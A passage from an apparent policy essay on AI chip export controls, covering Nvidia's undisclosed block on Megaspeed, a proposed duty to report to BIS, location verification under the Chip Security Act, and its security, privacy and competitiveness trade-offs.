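Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in 2025 without telling the government. Under a 30-day reporting rule like the one for banks, Nvidia would have had to tell BIS by July or November, depending on which account of the listing date is correct.

BIS was already investigating Megaspeed, but it would have learned about the unopened crates from the report and could have asked the Malaysian authorities to look inside. BIS could also have warned the server makers. If the report had arrived in July, they would have had four months' notice before Megaspeed's large import of GB300 chips in November. A report in November would probably have come too late to stop that shipment.

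Even the earlier report would have helped only if BIS had acted on it. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026. Caro argues that the government is poorly placed to police a company its own AI plans depend on, and notes that the Trump administration also approved H200 sales to China in return for a 25 percent cut of the sales. A reporting duty would not change those incentives, but it would create a record that Congress could later use to ask BIS what it had done.

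The duty to report every customer cut off for suspected diversion could also backfire, because a seller might keep a doubtful customer or claim to have dropped it for commercial reasons. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has reportedly given two different reasons for the Megaspeed block. A safer duty would apply to events that are hard to reinterpret, such as a refused inspection or more than a set number of missing chips.

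### Security, privacy and lost sales

China's government has objected to location tracking since before the Act had much chance of passing. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Chinese internet regulator's claim that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology." Nvidia denies that its products contain backdoors. According to The Decoder, software experts told Reuters that a chip's location can be verified without weakening its security.

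That is plausible for a system that only signs a random number, because the landmark never needs access to the customer's data. But any software that runs on millions of chips can have bugs, and an attacker who found one could use it against honest customers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that poorly designed requirements could erode trust in U.S. chips. It also criticizes an early draft of the Act for not specifying what would happen if someone compromised the secure part of the chip or faked its signals. Limiting what the software may send and having outside experts test it would address some of these concerns.

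A register raises a stronger privacy concern than location checks do. The country where a data center is located is rarely a secret. A register of every end user and its chips would reveal how much computing power each company and government has, so foreign intelligence services would want to steal it.

Some buyers may prefer a Chinese chip, or an older American one, to one that reports its location, though there is little evidence yet of how many. Huizenga's amendment provides for an annual review of foreign competition and lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they place an "undue burden" on U.S. competitiveness and two other conditions are met. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. The original bill (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) also offered the prospect of larger and faster shipments to partner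 countries if tracking made smuggling easier to detect. A Malaysian company waiting for a license might gladly install the software if it meant getting its servers sooner.

### Laptops, trucks and tractors

Teter told Congress that nobody knows where all of Dell's laptops or Toyota's trucks are. That is a fair description of most products, and the law has not required Nvidia to track its chips after a sale. But governments keep registers of trucks. An owner who sells one usually has to report the sale, and the police, unlike Toyota, can look up its license plate.

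Some manufacturers of expensive machines also track them. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had stolen John Deere farm equipment from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. The dealer tracked it by GPS to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometers away, and locked it remotely. An eight-chip server can cost as much as a combine harvester. It also needs a lot of electricity and usually a fast network connection, so it is harder to use unnoticed than a laptop.

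Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence for companies with large numbers of chips, so its customers evidently want to know where their chips are too. The tool could give Nvidia some of the information that Teter said nobody has, but only about customers who agree to install it.
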